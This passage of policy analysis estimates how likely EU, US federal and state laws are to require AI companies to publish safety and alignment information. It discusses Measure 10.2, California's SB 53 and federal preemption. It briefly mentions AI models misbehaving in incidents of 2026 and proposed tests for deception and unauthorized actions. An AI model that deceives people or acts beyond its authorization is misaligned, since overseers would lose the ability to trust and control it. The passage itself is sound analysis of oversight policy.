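**An unconditional EU duty to publish** has perhaps one chance in three of being adopted by 2036. It would require amending the Act, only two evaluations are scheduled before then, and the most recent amendments reduced the Act's requirements. A stronger Measure 10.2 is much more likely because it needs no new law. Lawmakers would have more reason to act if companies used the current condition to publish nothing about an important model, or if California's law disappeared and Europeans lost access to the reports published under it.

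**A duty that covers alignment measures** is also less likely than not, though there are more ways it could happen, since any one state, Congress or the EU could create it. Models misbehaved in the incidents of 2026, which gives lawmakers a reason to ask how companies train and test for good behavior. But the existing laws and the leading federal bill all focus on catastrophic risk, and companies will defend their training methods as trade secrets. Lawmakers are therefore more likely to require the results of alignment tests than a description of the training.

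California's next legislative session will give the first good evidence. If the state's transparency standards include tests for deception and unauthorized actions, other states could copy them, as they copied SB 53. If Congress first passes a law that overrides stricter state rules, states could not impose an alignment requirement, and it would have to come from Congress or the EU.
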